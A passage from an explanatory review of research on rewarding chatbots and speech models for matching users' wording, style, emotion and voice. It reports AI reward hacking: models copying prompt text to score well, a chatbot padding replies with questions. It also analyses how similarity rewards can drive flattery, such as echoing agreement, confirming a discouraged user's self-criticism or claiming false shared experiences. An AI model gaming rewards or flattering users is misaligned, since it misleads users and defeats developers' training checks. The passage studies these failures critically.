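| Predicted human level, BERT | 3.34 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| Actual human level, BERT | 3.30 | 3.11 | 3.47 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| Closest match, BERT | 3.46 | 3.18 | 3.89* | 3.50 | 3.86* |

Only the closest match significantly improved any rating. Contrary to expectation, the BERT measure improved ratings of both topic and style more than the word distance did, while the word distance improved empathy ratings more. Neither measure made replies significantly more natural or enjoyable.

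Imitating the human level of matching brought no significant gain, even though the program came close to that level. The chatbot's most probable replies differed from it by about 25% on average, while the replies chosen to imitate the actual human level differed by only 7 or 8%. Because people match some partners more than others, Kanezaki and colleagues also gave the prediction model the two users' positions in the follower network, but this did not help either.

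They conclude that, to make a good impression, a system should always match as closely as it can, and that the amount of matching people choose may not be best for their listeners.

### What the raters could not judge

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Two of the three improvements follow almost directly from the selection method, because a reply that resembles the message will usually stay on topic and sound similar. The gain in empathy is more informative, but it was significant only with the word distance.

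None of the five questions asked whether a reply was true, useful or flattering. If someone writes, "My exams start tomorrow and I'm dreading them," a chatbot that answers "I'm dreading mine too" matches closely and may seem sympathetic, but its reply is false because it has no exams. The test did not penalise replies for wrong or fawning content, and raters often favour agreeable replies anyway.

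The raters also had not written the messages themselves. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked both users and outsiders how similar a system's style was to the user's. Users' own sense of similarity correlated strongly and positively with their preferences, but it differed from the outsiders' judgments. Users may also feel more similar to a system because the conversation went well.

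Each rater judged a single reply, so nobody could tire of being echoed. The method could also choose only from the chatbot's own candidates, which limited how far matching could go. The closest of 40 plausible replies usually still responds to the message, whereas a model trained to maximise the same score could learn to copy it. The closest match with BERT scored higher than human replies for staying on topic (3.89 against 3.72), but Kanezaki and colleagues tested each only against the chatbot's most probable reply, not against each other.

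### Training a booking assistant to reuse words

Kumar and Dušek (2024), in *LEEETs-Dial*, retrained the model itself rather than only selecting replies. Their system helped users with tasks such as booking hotels and trains. It was based on AuGPT, a dialogue system built on the 2019 language model GPT-2. They trained it on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person helps another with such tasks.

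Kumar and Dušek measured matching mainly as the share of words in the reply that also occur in the user's last message. The human replies in MultiWOZ had an average overlap of 18.1%. They found no earlier work on the ideal amount of overlap for such a system, so they chose 25% as a desirable value, slightly above the human average, and did not try to improve on that choice.

They tried three methods:

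- **Weighting the examples.** Human replies with an overlap above 25% counted ten times as much in training as the others. In a smoother version, the weight rose gradually, from about 5 at the human average to about 10 at 25%.
- **Adding a loss.** At each word, the model paid a penalty of −α log(P), where P is the total probability it gave to words from the user's message and α sets the size of the penalty. If P rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty falls from 1.61α to 0.69α. It reaches zero only when the model gives all the probability to the user's words, so no amount of matching is ever enough.
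- **Supplying keywords.** The model received a list of words to reuse. In training, these were the words that the human reply had actually shared with the user's message. When the system was running there was no human reply, so it chose the words to which the model paid most attention. Using some of these automatically chosen words in training as well made the system much better at its task.

All three methods increased matching. The table also includes an older method, which generates several replies and picks the one that shares the most words and word pairs with the conversation. Success is the standard MultiWOZ score for completing the user's task. For the last column, people ranked seven systems by naturalness on 100 examples, where 1 is best.

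| System | Reply words taken from the user | User's words reused | Success | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 18.1% | 21.4% | – | – |
| Ordinary model | 20.7% | 24.5% | 65.8% | 4.18 |
| Weighted examples (threshold) | 22.9% | 30.9% | 68.6% | 3.16 |
| Keywords (5% chosen automatically) | 25.8% | 33.6% | 66.3% | 3.25 |
| Added loss, α = 0.2 | 23.7% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 4.17 |
| Added loss, α = 0.5 | 29.6% | 45.8% | 45.7% | – |
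| Picking the most overlap | 31.9% | 26.1% | 63.6% | 5.35 |

Weighting the examples gave the best average rank. The weighted system and the one with keywords each came first 26 times out of 100, compared with 5 for the ordinary model. Weighting also gave a higher success rate, but this is less certain because results varied by two or three percentage points between training runs.

The better rankings may not come from the matching itself. In one example, a user asks for eight train tickets and a reference number. The ordinary model gives the price and the number in a rather mechanical way. The model with weighted examples begins "I have booked your 8 tickets" and ends by offering more help, but leaves out the price, which the human reply included. In a sample of 200 replies, the weighted model's were about 26% longer than the human ones, and the ordinary model's were about 10% longer. People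 may have preferred the weighted model's replies for being fuller and more courteous rather than for repeating words. The evaluation was small and in-house, and it did not include the human replies, so it can't show whether a human level of matching would have done better.

### When more matching made replies worse

When Kumar and Dušek raised α, the weight on the added matching loss, from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of reply words taken from the user rose from 22.8% to 29.6%, but the success rate fell from 65.4% to 45.7%. Some replies scored well simply by repeating the user's phrases. Without a further loss to discourage repetition, the method produced only nonsensical repeats of the user's words.

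Picking the reply with the most overlap resembles Kanezaki and colleagues' closest match, yet it ranked worst of the seven. One reason is that the overlap score favours short replies, which Kumar and Dušek describe as less polite and less interactive. A ten-word reply with two words from the user has an overlap of 20%, and deleting five of the other words doubles this to 40%. Kanezaki and colleagues' measures did not reward brevity, and their program also took the probability of each reply into account. Choosing the closest match can therefore lead to very different behaviour depending on the score used.

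Length had the opposite effect with GPT-4. When Kumar and Dušek prompted it to match the user's vocabulary, it reused 54% of the user's words, more than twice as many as the ordinary model. But its replies were about three times as long as the human ones, so only 17% of their words came from the user, the lowest share of any system in that test. A developer could call GPT-4 the most or the least matched system, depending on which percentage they used.

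High matching also did badly with human judges in Yu (2021), *Entrainment in Human-to-Human Dialogue*, a doctoral thesis from Pittsburgh. Yu trained a model to distinguish real replies from random ones in discussions between Wikipedia editors, and used its score as the degree of matching. Yu then trained a second model to write replies, with this score as an input. Yu could set the score to 0.33, 0.66 or 0.99 to request low, medium or high matching.

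The high setting did best on automatic measures, with the most varied vocabulary and the most overlap with what the editors actually wrote. Four judges then rated replies to 100 messages from 0 to 4. Fluency fell significantly, from 2.96 at the low setting to 2.42 at the high one, while ratings for relevance and information hardly changed (1.01 and 0.98). The low setting had the highest combined score of the seven models, and the high setting had the lowest.

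This does not mean that the judges disliked matching, because the score controlled how strongly the model used the conversation when writing. The low setting may have led the model to write safe, generic sentences, which are easy to make fluent. Yu observed that the high setting often produced long sentences with repeated phrases. The score also mixes matching with relevance, because the first model learned it by identifying which reply belonged to a conversation.

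### Which words to match

Before Kumar and Dušek trained their model to match the user, it already shared slightly more words with the user than people did, so by that measure it was over-converging. But Shi, Sen and Lipani (2023), in *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems*, tested AuGPT on the same collection of conversations and found too little matching.

The difference probably arises because Shi and colleagues counted only noun phrases, such as "price range", that both speakers had used so far in the conversation. Human helpers used an average of 0.798 of these phrases per turn, compared with 0.676 for AuGPT and between 0.558 and 0.719 for three other systems. In one conversation, the user asked for a "confirmation number". The human helper used the same term, but all four systems gave a "reference number", probably because that phrase was more common in their training data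 or templates.

A system can thus repeat plenty of a user's ordinary words and still miss the few terms the user has chosen. Matching those terms has the clearest practical purpose, because a different term may make the user wonder whether it means something else. *選択性を考慮した語彙エントレインメント尺度* (Moriya, Sato and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that gives more weight to a shared word when the speaker could naturally have used another, so "confirmation number" would count for more than a word with no good alternative.

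Shi and colleagues argue that a system should balance adopting the user's terms with using its own consistently, so they do not recommend maximising their own score either.

### Keeping the target stable

Consistency matters more in a whole conversation than in a single reply. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 Americans talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For about half, the chatbot adapted its style to the user's at every turn, and for the rest it kept a fixed style. Contrary to Brandt and Wang's prediction, users found the adapting chatbot less personal and, by about 0.35 standard deviations, less satisfying. Users also judged it less adaptive, although a linguistic analysis showed that it kept closer to their style over time.

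Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes from turn to turn made the chatbot seem incoherent. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the ratings. The experiment also compared adapting with not adapting, rather than human-like matching with maximum matching. Still, it tested real users over several turns, and its result is a reason not to apply Kanezaki and colleagues' advice to whole conversations.

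A chatbot can keep adapting to the user's style but limit how much its own style changes. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) uses simulations to compare unlimited adaptation with several restricted versions, such as capping how far the chatbot's style moves or having it follow a running average of the user's style.

Another option is to match the user's usual vocabulary instead of their latest message. Schaaij, Boumans and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue*, tested how much speech this would require. They took transcripts of 50 long interviews with elderly Dutch veterans, built a vocabulary profile from the start of each, and checked whether the words in the profile kept appearing later in the interview.

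Ten minutes of speech was enough for a useful profile, while five minutes was clearly worse. Larger profiles covered more of what the speaker said later, but a smaller share of the words in them came up again. The best compromise was a profile of 50 words and a few recurring phrases. The words were the speaker's most frequent: ten each of nouns, pronouns, verbs and adverbs, and five each of adjectives and conjunctions. Nouns and adjectives were the least stable, probably because they depend on the topic. The profiles worked about as well at the end of an interview as near the beginning, but the researchers did not test them over weeks or months.

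Schaaij and colleagues want to use such profiles in a voice agent for people with dementia, who may struggle to find a word or use the wrong one. An agent that copied the latest message could repeat the mistake. But a profile can also record habits that an agent should not copy. People with dementia tend to use fewer nouns and more pronouns, and an agent that did the same might say "she's bringing it later" when "your daughter is bringing your glasses later" would be easier to follow. They have not yet tested the profiles in an agent, so it is unknown whether listeners would find such an agent easier to understand or more pleasant to talk to.

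## The MIT chatbot: from style matching to a reward for similar content

Kumar and Dušek's added loss showed that a model can raise its word overlap by repeating the user's phrases. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Google had earlier used word overlap as one reward and similarity of meaning as another. Their paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), cites the speed-dating study by Ireland and colleagues as one reason for rewarding similarity. However, that study compared rates of function words, and neither MIT reward measures style. If a user writes "gonna grab some food, starving", the reply "You intend to eat because you are extremely hungry" is close in meaning but very different in style.

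### Why the reward changed from style to content

The change began in an earlier paper by the same group, *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019). Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues looked for automatic scores that would predict how people rate a chatbot. They justify measuring similarity of words and meaning by noting that language style matching predicts stable relationships and cohesive groups. Their main tool was a sentence embedding, which represents a sentence as a list of 4,096 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar lists.

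Jaques and colleagues explain in an appendix why they rewarded similar meaning instead of similar style. Ideally, they write, a chatbot would adapt its style to each new user, but most chatbots at the time could not stay on a topic for more than a few turns. Rewarding similar meaning was intended to keep the chatbot on the subject. This was a reasonable priority, since better-matched pronouns would not have fixed replies like the one in a sample conversation where a user asked how the chatbot was and it answered that it was going to be a pharmacist "one day at a time".

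But the speed-dating result doesn't support the new reward, because LSM doesn't count nouns or main verbs, while a score for similar meaning depends mostly on the topic.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 conversations that users rated highest with the 100 they rated lowest. The chatbot's words were closer in meaning to the user's in the highest-rated conversations, and users tended to leave when the replies were dissimilar. As with Kawano's correlations, this may simply be because the similar replies were more relevant.

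They also warned against too much similarity. When they let chatbots talk to themselves, extreme similarity between consecutive messages correlated with lower human ratings, especially for the diversity of replies.

### Screening the rewards against users' votes

To collect training data, the group put more than 40 chatbots on a website where anyone could talk to them. The chatbots had learned from film scripts or casual conversations on Reddit. Users could vote each reply up or down with buttons beside it. After removing profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs, Jaques and colleagues had 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply.

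They then calculated 30 candidate rewards for these replies. Some measured the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked a question. Others measured the user's reaction, such as laughter, which a program detected from strings like "ha" and "lol". A third group compared the user's message with the reply. For each candidate, the researchers checked whether the average was higher for replies that users voted up than for those they voted down or ignored.

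Length of conversation and specificity failed this test. Among the scores that compared the two speakers, word overlap and similarity of meaning passed. The candidates also included a score for similar emotion, but it did not enter the final reward. The researchers combined eight scores, with these weights:

- 15% each for word overlap, similarity of meaning, avoiding repeated words within a reply, and avoiding them across the conversation
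- 10% each for the user's positive emotion, the user's laughter, the chatbot's positive emotion, and asking questions

Similarity to the user thus made up 30% of the total.

This kind of screening can rule out a bad candidate, but it can't show that a remaining one is safe to maximise. The votes show that users preferred the more similar replies among those that 40 weak chatbots produced, and many of the less similar replies were probably irrelevant. A chatbot that maximises similarity will produce replies outside this range, including close copies of the user's message, and the votes are little evidence of how users would react to those. Users also voted rarely, so each average for voted replies uses only a small part of the data.

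### Training on stored conversations

Kawano's chatbot wrote new replies during training and received a reward for each. The MIT chatbots learned only from the stored exchanges, a method called offline reinforcement learning. With this method, developers can inspect a chatbot before it talks to anyone and keep abusive users from teaching it to be abusive.

Jaques and colleagues used a form of Q-learning. At each point in a reply, the program estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next word in a 20,000-word vocabulary. At the end of the reply, the estimate also takes the user's answer into account, so laughter or a happier tone from the user can affect the chatbot's choice of words.

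The program looks for the word with the highest estimate, but its estimates are unreliable for word sequences that seldom occur in the data, and some will be much too high by chance. A chatbot learning from live conversations would try such a sequence, get a poor response and correct the estimate, but one trained offline, on a fixed set of conversations, keeps the error and learns to prefer nonsense.

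The researchers used two remedies. First, the program calculated each estimate of future reward five times, each time with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and kept the lowest. Where the data are thin, the five results differ widely, so the lowest is well below the average and the chatbot has less reason to choose that word. Second, they added a penalty for leaving the original language model:

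objective = (expected reward) / 2 − KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average, over the words that the new model chooses, of log(new probability / original probability). Suppose training raises the probability of a word from 0.2 to 0.4. Each use of the word then adds a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. If the original probability was only 0.001, raising it to 0.4 makes the penalty log 400, or 5.99. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the chatbot changes its preferences among plausible words, but large when it favors words that make no sense in context.

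Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited the reward for questions. It asked one in every turn, filled every reply to the 30-word limit and wrote phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote ordinary sentences such as "i'm so excited to meet new people".

The penalty doesn't favour honest or useful sentences over other ordinary ones. "You're right" is a common reply, so a chatbot can say it more often with little penalty. After training, Jaques and colleagues noticed that their chatbots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive. They measured this by counting phrases from several lists. The list of supportive phrases includes "you're right" and "that's a good idea", but the counts cover whole lists, so they don't show how much of the change was agreement. The change may also have had little to do with similarity, because the chatbots rewarded for making users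 laugh became especially supportive and cheerful.

### How users rated each reward

To compare the rewards, the researchers trained a separate chatbot on each kind of reward, all with the penalty. They recruited 80 people to talk to the chatbots for at least six turns each. Users rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether its replies fitted the conversation) and empathy, so the sum could range from 5 to 35. The table gives three of the five ratings and the sum, with its 95% margin of error. The last row comes from a separate test of the original model, before any reinforcement learning.

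| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Relatedness | Summed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 2.48 | 2.95 | 2.63 | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| Word similarity (overlap) | 2.58 | 2.98 | 2.45 | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Users' votes | 2.53 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User's positive emotion | 2.60 | 2.90 | 2.38 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| User's laughter | 2.53 | 3.05 | 2.25 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Asking questions | 2.43 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
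| Similarity of meaning (sentence embeddings) | 2.05 | 2.38 | 2.03 | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Chatbot's positive emotion | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 12.05 ± 1.91 |
| None (original model) | 2.65 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |

No reward produced a higher total than the original model. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, because each chatbot received only about 40 ratings. For example, word similarity scored 1.75 points higher than similarity of meaning, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.4 if the ratings are independent. Word similarity scored 1.43 points lower than the original model, which could also be due to chance. Jaques and colleagues say that implicit signals outperformed users' votes, but only two of the seven other rewards had a higher total than votes, and neither difference was significant.

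The evidence against rewarding similar meaning is stronger. The chatbot trained with that reward scored 3.18 points below the original model, with an interval of about 0.6 to 5.8. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) also reports a poor result, from an earlier experiment by the same group. That experiment used 14,232 exchanges and a larger original model that had learned to track topic and emotion. Similarity of meaning had the lowest total of the eight rewards, at 12.43. The 2020 paper gives a total of 18.59 for the larger model without reinforcement learning.

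The researchers rewarded similar meaning to keep the chatbot on topic, but users gave that chatbot 2.03 for relatedness, compared with 2.43 for the original model. Rewarding word similarity made almost no difference, with a rating of 2.45. One possible reason for the lower rating is that a reply can restate what the user said without answering it. Another is that the training failed. Jaques and colleagues found in 2019 that some chatbots did not increase their own reward in conversations with new users, so the low ratings may not mean that people dislike similarity.

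Lower diversity accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall for word similarity and half of that for similar meaning. This fits the warning from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, but every other reward lowered diversity too. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the chatbots produced only the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

Combining the rewards did not solve the problem. Although all eight had passed the screening, the chatbot trained on them together with the same algorithm had a total of 11.30, lower than any chatbot in the single-reward test. In 2019, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had combined similar measures into a score that correlated above 0.7 with users' average ratings of twelve chatbots, but none of those chatbots had been trained to raise the score. Once a chatbot is trained to raise such a score, the score may no longer correlate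 with quality.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards "proved insufficient to achieve higher human quality ratings", at least with the data they had, and that the rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good. They leave open what a chatbot should optimise, and suggest looking for rewards that depend on many turns.

### Echoed wording, agreement and the word "not"

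A chatbot may get a higher reward by agreeing with the user, even though neither word overlap nor similar meaning was designed to reward agreement. The effect depends on the score, as a constructed example shows. A user writes, "I think I was right to quit my job." The table shows the share of each reply's words that also occur in the user's message. Kumar and Dušek used this overlap measure, while Jaques and colleagues don't give a formula for theirs.

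| Constructed reply | Words taken from the user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You were right to quit your job" | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |
| "I do not think you were right to quit your job" | 6 of 11 | 0.55 |
| "You may regret leaving without another offer" | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The first two replies take opposite sides but score almost the same. The third also questions the decision and gives a reason, but it scores zero because it uses different words. A supportive reply such as "Good for you, that place made you miserable" would also score zero. Overlap therefore favours echoed wording much more than agreement. A chatbot trained on it could freely contradict users in their own words, but would lose reward for raising a consideration they had not mentioned.

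LSM gives a different result and directly penalises disagreement in this case, even though it is meant to measure style. The user's message contains no negation, so the agreeing reply scores 1 for the negation class and the reply with "not" scores 0.

The negation class rewards a reply for using negations when the user does. If a user writes "I can't do this", the reply "You can't do this" scores 1 for negations and "You can do this" scores 0. An agent rewarded for LSM might therefore learn to confirm a discouraged user's low opinion of themselves. The effect will usually be weaker in long messages, which are more likely to contain some negations whatever view they express.

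A developer could leave negations out of the score, but other word classes also carry some content. For example, "but" is a conjunction, so "You were right, but check your savings" scores 0 for conjunctions against the same message, while plain approval scores 1. Removing every class that can express a reservation would leave much less of the user's style to match.

Many sentence embeddings place a statement close to its denial, because the two share a subject and most of their words. With such an embedding, a reply that agrees with the user will get nearly the same reward as one that disagrees. An embedding that separates them well might make a worse reward, because the agreeing reply should then be closer to the user's message and score higher.

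Before training, developers can test for these effects by writing pairs of replies that express the same view in different styles, and pairs that express opposite views in the same style. A reward for style should differ between the two replies in the first kind of pair and be nearly equal in the second. Similar wording makes it easier to isolate the effect of the view, but the test also has to include replies like the warning about another offer, which differ from the user in both wording and opinion.

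### A reward for attention that led to copying

A reward can cause copying even if it does not count shared words. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) describes a model trained to play patients with substance use disorder so that new counsellors could practise. The model received a patient's history, a psychological feature to express (such as a belief or a way of coping) and a question from the counsellor, and had to answer as the patient would.

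The researchers wanted the answer to reflect both the feature and the question, so they rewarded attention to those parts of the prompt. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that control how much each new word draws on each earlier word. The reward rose as the weights on those parts increased for the words of the answer. A second reward favoured longer answers, with a penalty below 40 words and the maximum at 130 words or more.

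In tests with only one of the attention rewards, many answers closely repeated or directly copied the part of the prompt that the reward favoured. The researchers measured this with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in single words:

| Reward used in training | Overlap with the feature | Overlap with the question | Answers under 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the feature only | 0.532 | 0.028 | 98.4% |
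| Attention to the question only | 0.023 | 0.647 | 94.7% |
| Length only | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0% |
| Attention to both, plus length | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0% |

Naduvilakandy and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking. If a counsellor asks "What do you do when you feel like drinking?" and the patient repeats the question, the counsellor learns nothing, even though the reply draws heavily on the right part of the prompt. High overlap alone would have made these models look responsive, and the researchers recognised the problem by reading the answers.

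They conclude that the combined reward better balances following the prompt and sounding natural. The length reward may explain much of this result. A counsellor's question is short, so copying it once can't produce a 40-word answer, and the model trained on length alone copied about as little as the one trained on the full reward. The experiment did not include a model rewarded for attention to both parts but not for length, so it can't separate the two explanations.

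A chatbot rewarded for matching its user could easily get around a similar fix by repeating the user's message and then adding general remarks until the reply was long enough. The penalty that Jaques and colleagues used might not prevent this either. Current language models readily repeat text from a prompt, so copying may already be fairly probable under the original model.

### A dialect reward with terms for meaning

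Another way to prevent copying is to reward style and meaning separately, and to compare the response's meaning with something other than the user's message. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train models to write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. The developers chose the dialect in advance, so the models didn't match individual users, but the same kind of reward could be used to train an agent that adapts to its user's style.

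The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.8 × dialect + 0.1 × COMET + 0.1 × cosine similarity

For the dialect score, a classifier takes a list of dialect features, such as "me brother" for "my brother" in Northern British English, and estimates the probability that a reply contains each one. The score rises with the sum of these probabilities. COMET was developed to judge translations, and cosine similarity compares sentence embeddings. Both compare the model's reply with a stored reply to the same prompt, so the model loses reward if it drifts from the stored reply in order to fit in more dialect features.

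These terms would give some protection against copying, because a word-for-word repeat of the user's message will usually be far in meaning from a good stored answer. They would also discourage replies that leave out most of the stored answer, and jumbles of common words that can score well on a simple overlap measure.

The weights limit this protection. Painter and colleagues measured all three scores in standard deviations before adding them. A reply that gains one standard deviation on the dialect score earns a higher total reward unless its losses on the two meaning scores add up to more than eight standard deviations. They tried dialect weights of 0.5, 0.66 and 0.8 and chose the highest because training was most stable with it. With the lower weights, the meaning scores stopped improving sooner.

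A small change of wording can also reverse a reply's meaning without lowering the scores much. If the stored reply is "I do not think you were right to quit your job", a version without "not" keeps ten of its eleven words and the same topic, so a general similarity score may fall only slightly. A separate check for contradiction between the two replies would address this more directly.

Adding terms for meaning to the reward also cannot improve the style score itself. Painter and colleagues compared three training methods, two of which used this reward. The third, direct preference optimisation, learned from pairs of a dialect reply and the same reply in standard English. In GRPO, one of the reward-based methods, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO achieved the highest dialect score in all three model families.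 But when people compared the three methods, which they did for only one family, they judged GRPO's replies the least dialectal for all three varieties. People also showed no consistent preference for GRPO over the model before this training.

This comparison is small, with two judges for each dialect and 25 prompts, and the judges often disagreed. However, a separate count of dialect markers supports its result, with GRPO producing the fewest recognisable markers in two of the three families. The researchers note that their list of markers comes from an atlas of the features that occur in a variety, whether or not people associate them with it. The reward therefore encouraged whatever the classifier could detect. They also warn that the rule-based program they used to create dialect examples may introduce stereotyped patterns, which is a greater danger for an agent that imitates its user,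 since clumsy matching can sound like mockery.

The most important limit is that reward terms for meaning keep a reply close to the stored reply, including its errors and flattery. A live conversation has no stored reply, just as Kawano's chatbot had no human reply to use as its target. A developer could have one model write a plain draft without access to the user's writing style, and reward a second model for changing the draft's style while keeping its meaning. This would make it harder for style matching to change the answer. But the first model still needs the content of the user's message, and if it already tends to tell people that they were right to quit their jobs, the second model will repeat that answer in the user's style.

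## Rewards for tone, emotion and timing in speech models

The rewards described so far score only the words of a reply. Current speech models generate the voice as well, and researchers have begun to train them with rewards for how a reply sounds and when it begins. Suppose a caller whose bank has charged them twice is shouting at 200 words a minute. A developer could reward the agent's voice for any of three things:

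- Sounding like the user. The reward rises as the agent's pitch, loudness and pace approach the caller's, so a loud, hurried reply scores highest.
- Sounding like a good human reply. The reward compares the agent with a recording of someone answering a similar call. If that person spoke evenly at 160 words a minute, an even voice scores highest, but if the person was curt, so does a curt one.
- Sounding right for the moment. A listener, a trained model or the caller's own reaction determines the score. A slow, firm voice will probably do best.

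With a relaxed caller, all three might favour the same voice. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant whose reply style is "calm, chill, soothing" for a "very relaxed" user but "calm, firm, controlled" for a "very angry" one. The model in *EchoChat* (2026) selected a comforting voice for a user who asked "Who needs peace and quiet anyway?" in a tone of contemptuous frustration. People seem to respond similarly. In a role-swapping study, *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025), participants mostly answered angry, sad or fearful speech in a neutral tone, and showed a wider range of emotion when the speech was happy.

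No speech system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to be trained with a reward for matching its user's voice, though companies may use such rewards without publishing them. The closest is *PRISM* (2026), which calculates its voice settings by rule, much as the Columbia avatar did. If a user pauses often, the system inserts short pauses after punctuation, and it can adjust its speaking rate and loudness to fit the user's rhythm.

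A user's tone can affect how well a model stays in character without changing the model's voice much. *RoleBreak* (2026) tested a role-playing model with the same words spoken in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices. The model's score for staying in character varied by 5.6 points, but its score for emotion in its own speech varied by only 0.5.

### A reward model trained on real and synthetic voices

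A reward model learns from pairs of examples to give higher scores to the better one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, built one to judge whether a spoken reply fits the conversation before it. The input is the audio and transcript of the earlier turns, together with a candidate reply. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, and added a layer that turns its internal representation of the dialogue into a single number. Training minimises

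loss = −log σ(score of preferred version − score of rejected version)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 1.65 gives 0.84. A further term keeps the scores centred on zero.

In 10,856 of the 13,356 pairs, the preferred version is a recording of people talking (from YouTube, acted scenes or studio dialogues), and the rejected version is synthetic speech with the same words. In the other 2,500, both versions are synthetic, and the preferred one has more conversational wording, with fillers and sentence fragments. Listeners did not choose the preferred versions.

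These pairs teach the model to distinguish human speech from synthetic speech, which is only part of recognising a fitting reply. A bank employee who snaps at the angry caller would count as better than a synthetic voice that stays calm. No pair contrasts a suitable human tone with an unsuitable one. The loss also uses a separate context for each version, which suggests that the earlier turns in the rejected version were synthetic too. If so, the reward model could identify the preferred version without comparing the reply's tone with the earlier turns.

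The larger of the two versions picked the human recording in 96.6% of the test pairs, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.1% for GPT-4o Audio. It was right about every YouTube pair, perhaps partly because it detected the recording conditions. Lu and colleagues also tested it on three unfamiliar speech synthesisers, and its accuracy was between 91% and 98%, so it doesn't depend on the flaws of one synthesiser. However, the task was still to tell human speech from synthetic.

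Three annotators judged each of 20 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the label 76.7% of the time, less often than the reward model did. The sample is small, but it suggests the model has learned some differences that listeners don't notice or don't care about.

The scores also depend on the type of recording. Preferred YouTube dialogues scored around 0.8, while the median for preferred studio dialogues was −0.24. A speech model trained to raise the score might learn to sound like a YouTube recording. Lu and colleagues warn that a model could exploit such shortcuts during training. They have not yet used the reward to train a dialogue model.

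Other groups have built similar scorers. *WavReward* (2025) scores a reply on its content and on whether its sound fits what the user asked for, and *ParaS2S* (2025) uses a scorer's ratings of spoken replies as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' scores matched people's judgments less closely on how a reply sounded than on what it meant. They therefore let the reward change only the model's text, and kept its voice stable by training the model to imitate example replies.

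### Similarity to a recorded human reply

In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) rewarded a system for four qualities, including how similar its reply was in emotion to a real person's. They used about 300 hours of telephone conversations from Switchboard. At each turn, the system wrote ten possible replies and spoke each one in ten ways.

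The researchers then chose pairs of better and worse replies for each quality. A language model judged content, and automatic tools estimated audio quality and counted the words a speech recogniser got wrong. For emotion, a program converted each recording into a list of numbers and compared it with the list for the person's actual reply. The most similar version became the preferred one and the least similar the rejected one, if the gap was large enough. Both versions had the same words, so they differed only in how they sounded.

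The system learned from 165,700 such pairs through direct preference optimisation. With "gap" meaning log P(preferred) − log P(rejected), the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [gap in the new model − gap in the original model])

where β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred version becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was before training.

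Each figure in the table's second row comes from a system trained only for that column's quality. The emotion column gives the average rank among five systems, where a lower number means the system's reply was closer to the human reply.

| Training | Content (0–10) | Audio quality | Word errors (%) | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| One quality at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
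| Content, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

Training on emotion alone brought the voice closer to the human replies. Training on all four qualities improved the other three scores but left the voice further from the human replies than at the start. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content reward favoured safe, generic replies with less emotion. The emotion pairs were also the smallest of the four sets, at 13% of the total. All these scores are automatic, so they don't show whether listeners would have noticed the difference.

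The emotion reward compares the system's reply with the reply in the recording, not with the user's speech. If a caller shouts and the person in the recording answers calmly, the reward favors a calm voice. The system can therefore learn to match its users only as much as the people in the recordings matched their partners.

But the recorded person usually said something different from the system. Someone who hears that a friend's dog has died might say "Oh no" very sadly, while the system asks how old the dog was. The reward favours asking the question just as sadly, which may sound overdone. As with Kawano's targets, the standard is only one person's reply.

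### Clear speech with flat pitch

Rewarding intelligibility can remove the expression from a voice. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech synthesiser on conversations from a call centre and then applied GRPO, the method that Painter and colleagues used for dialects. The reward combined two scores, each between 0 and 1:

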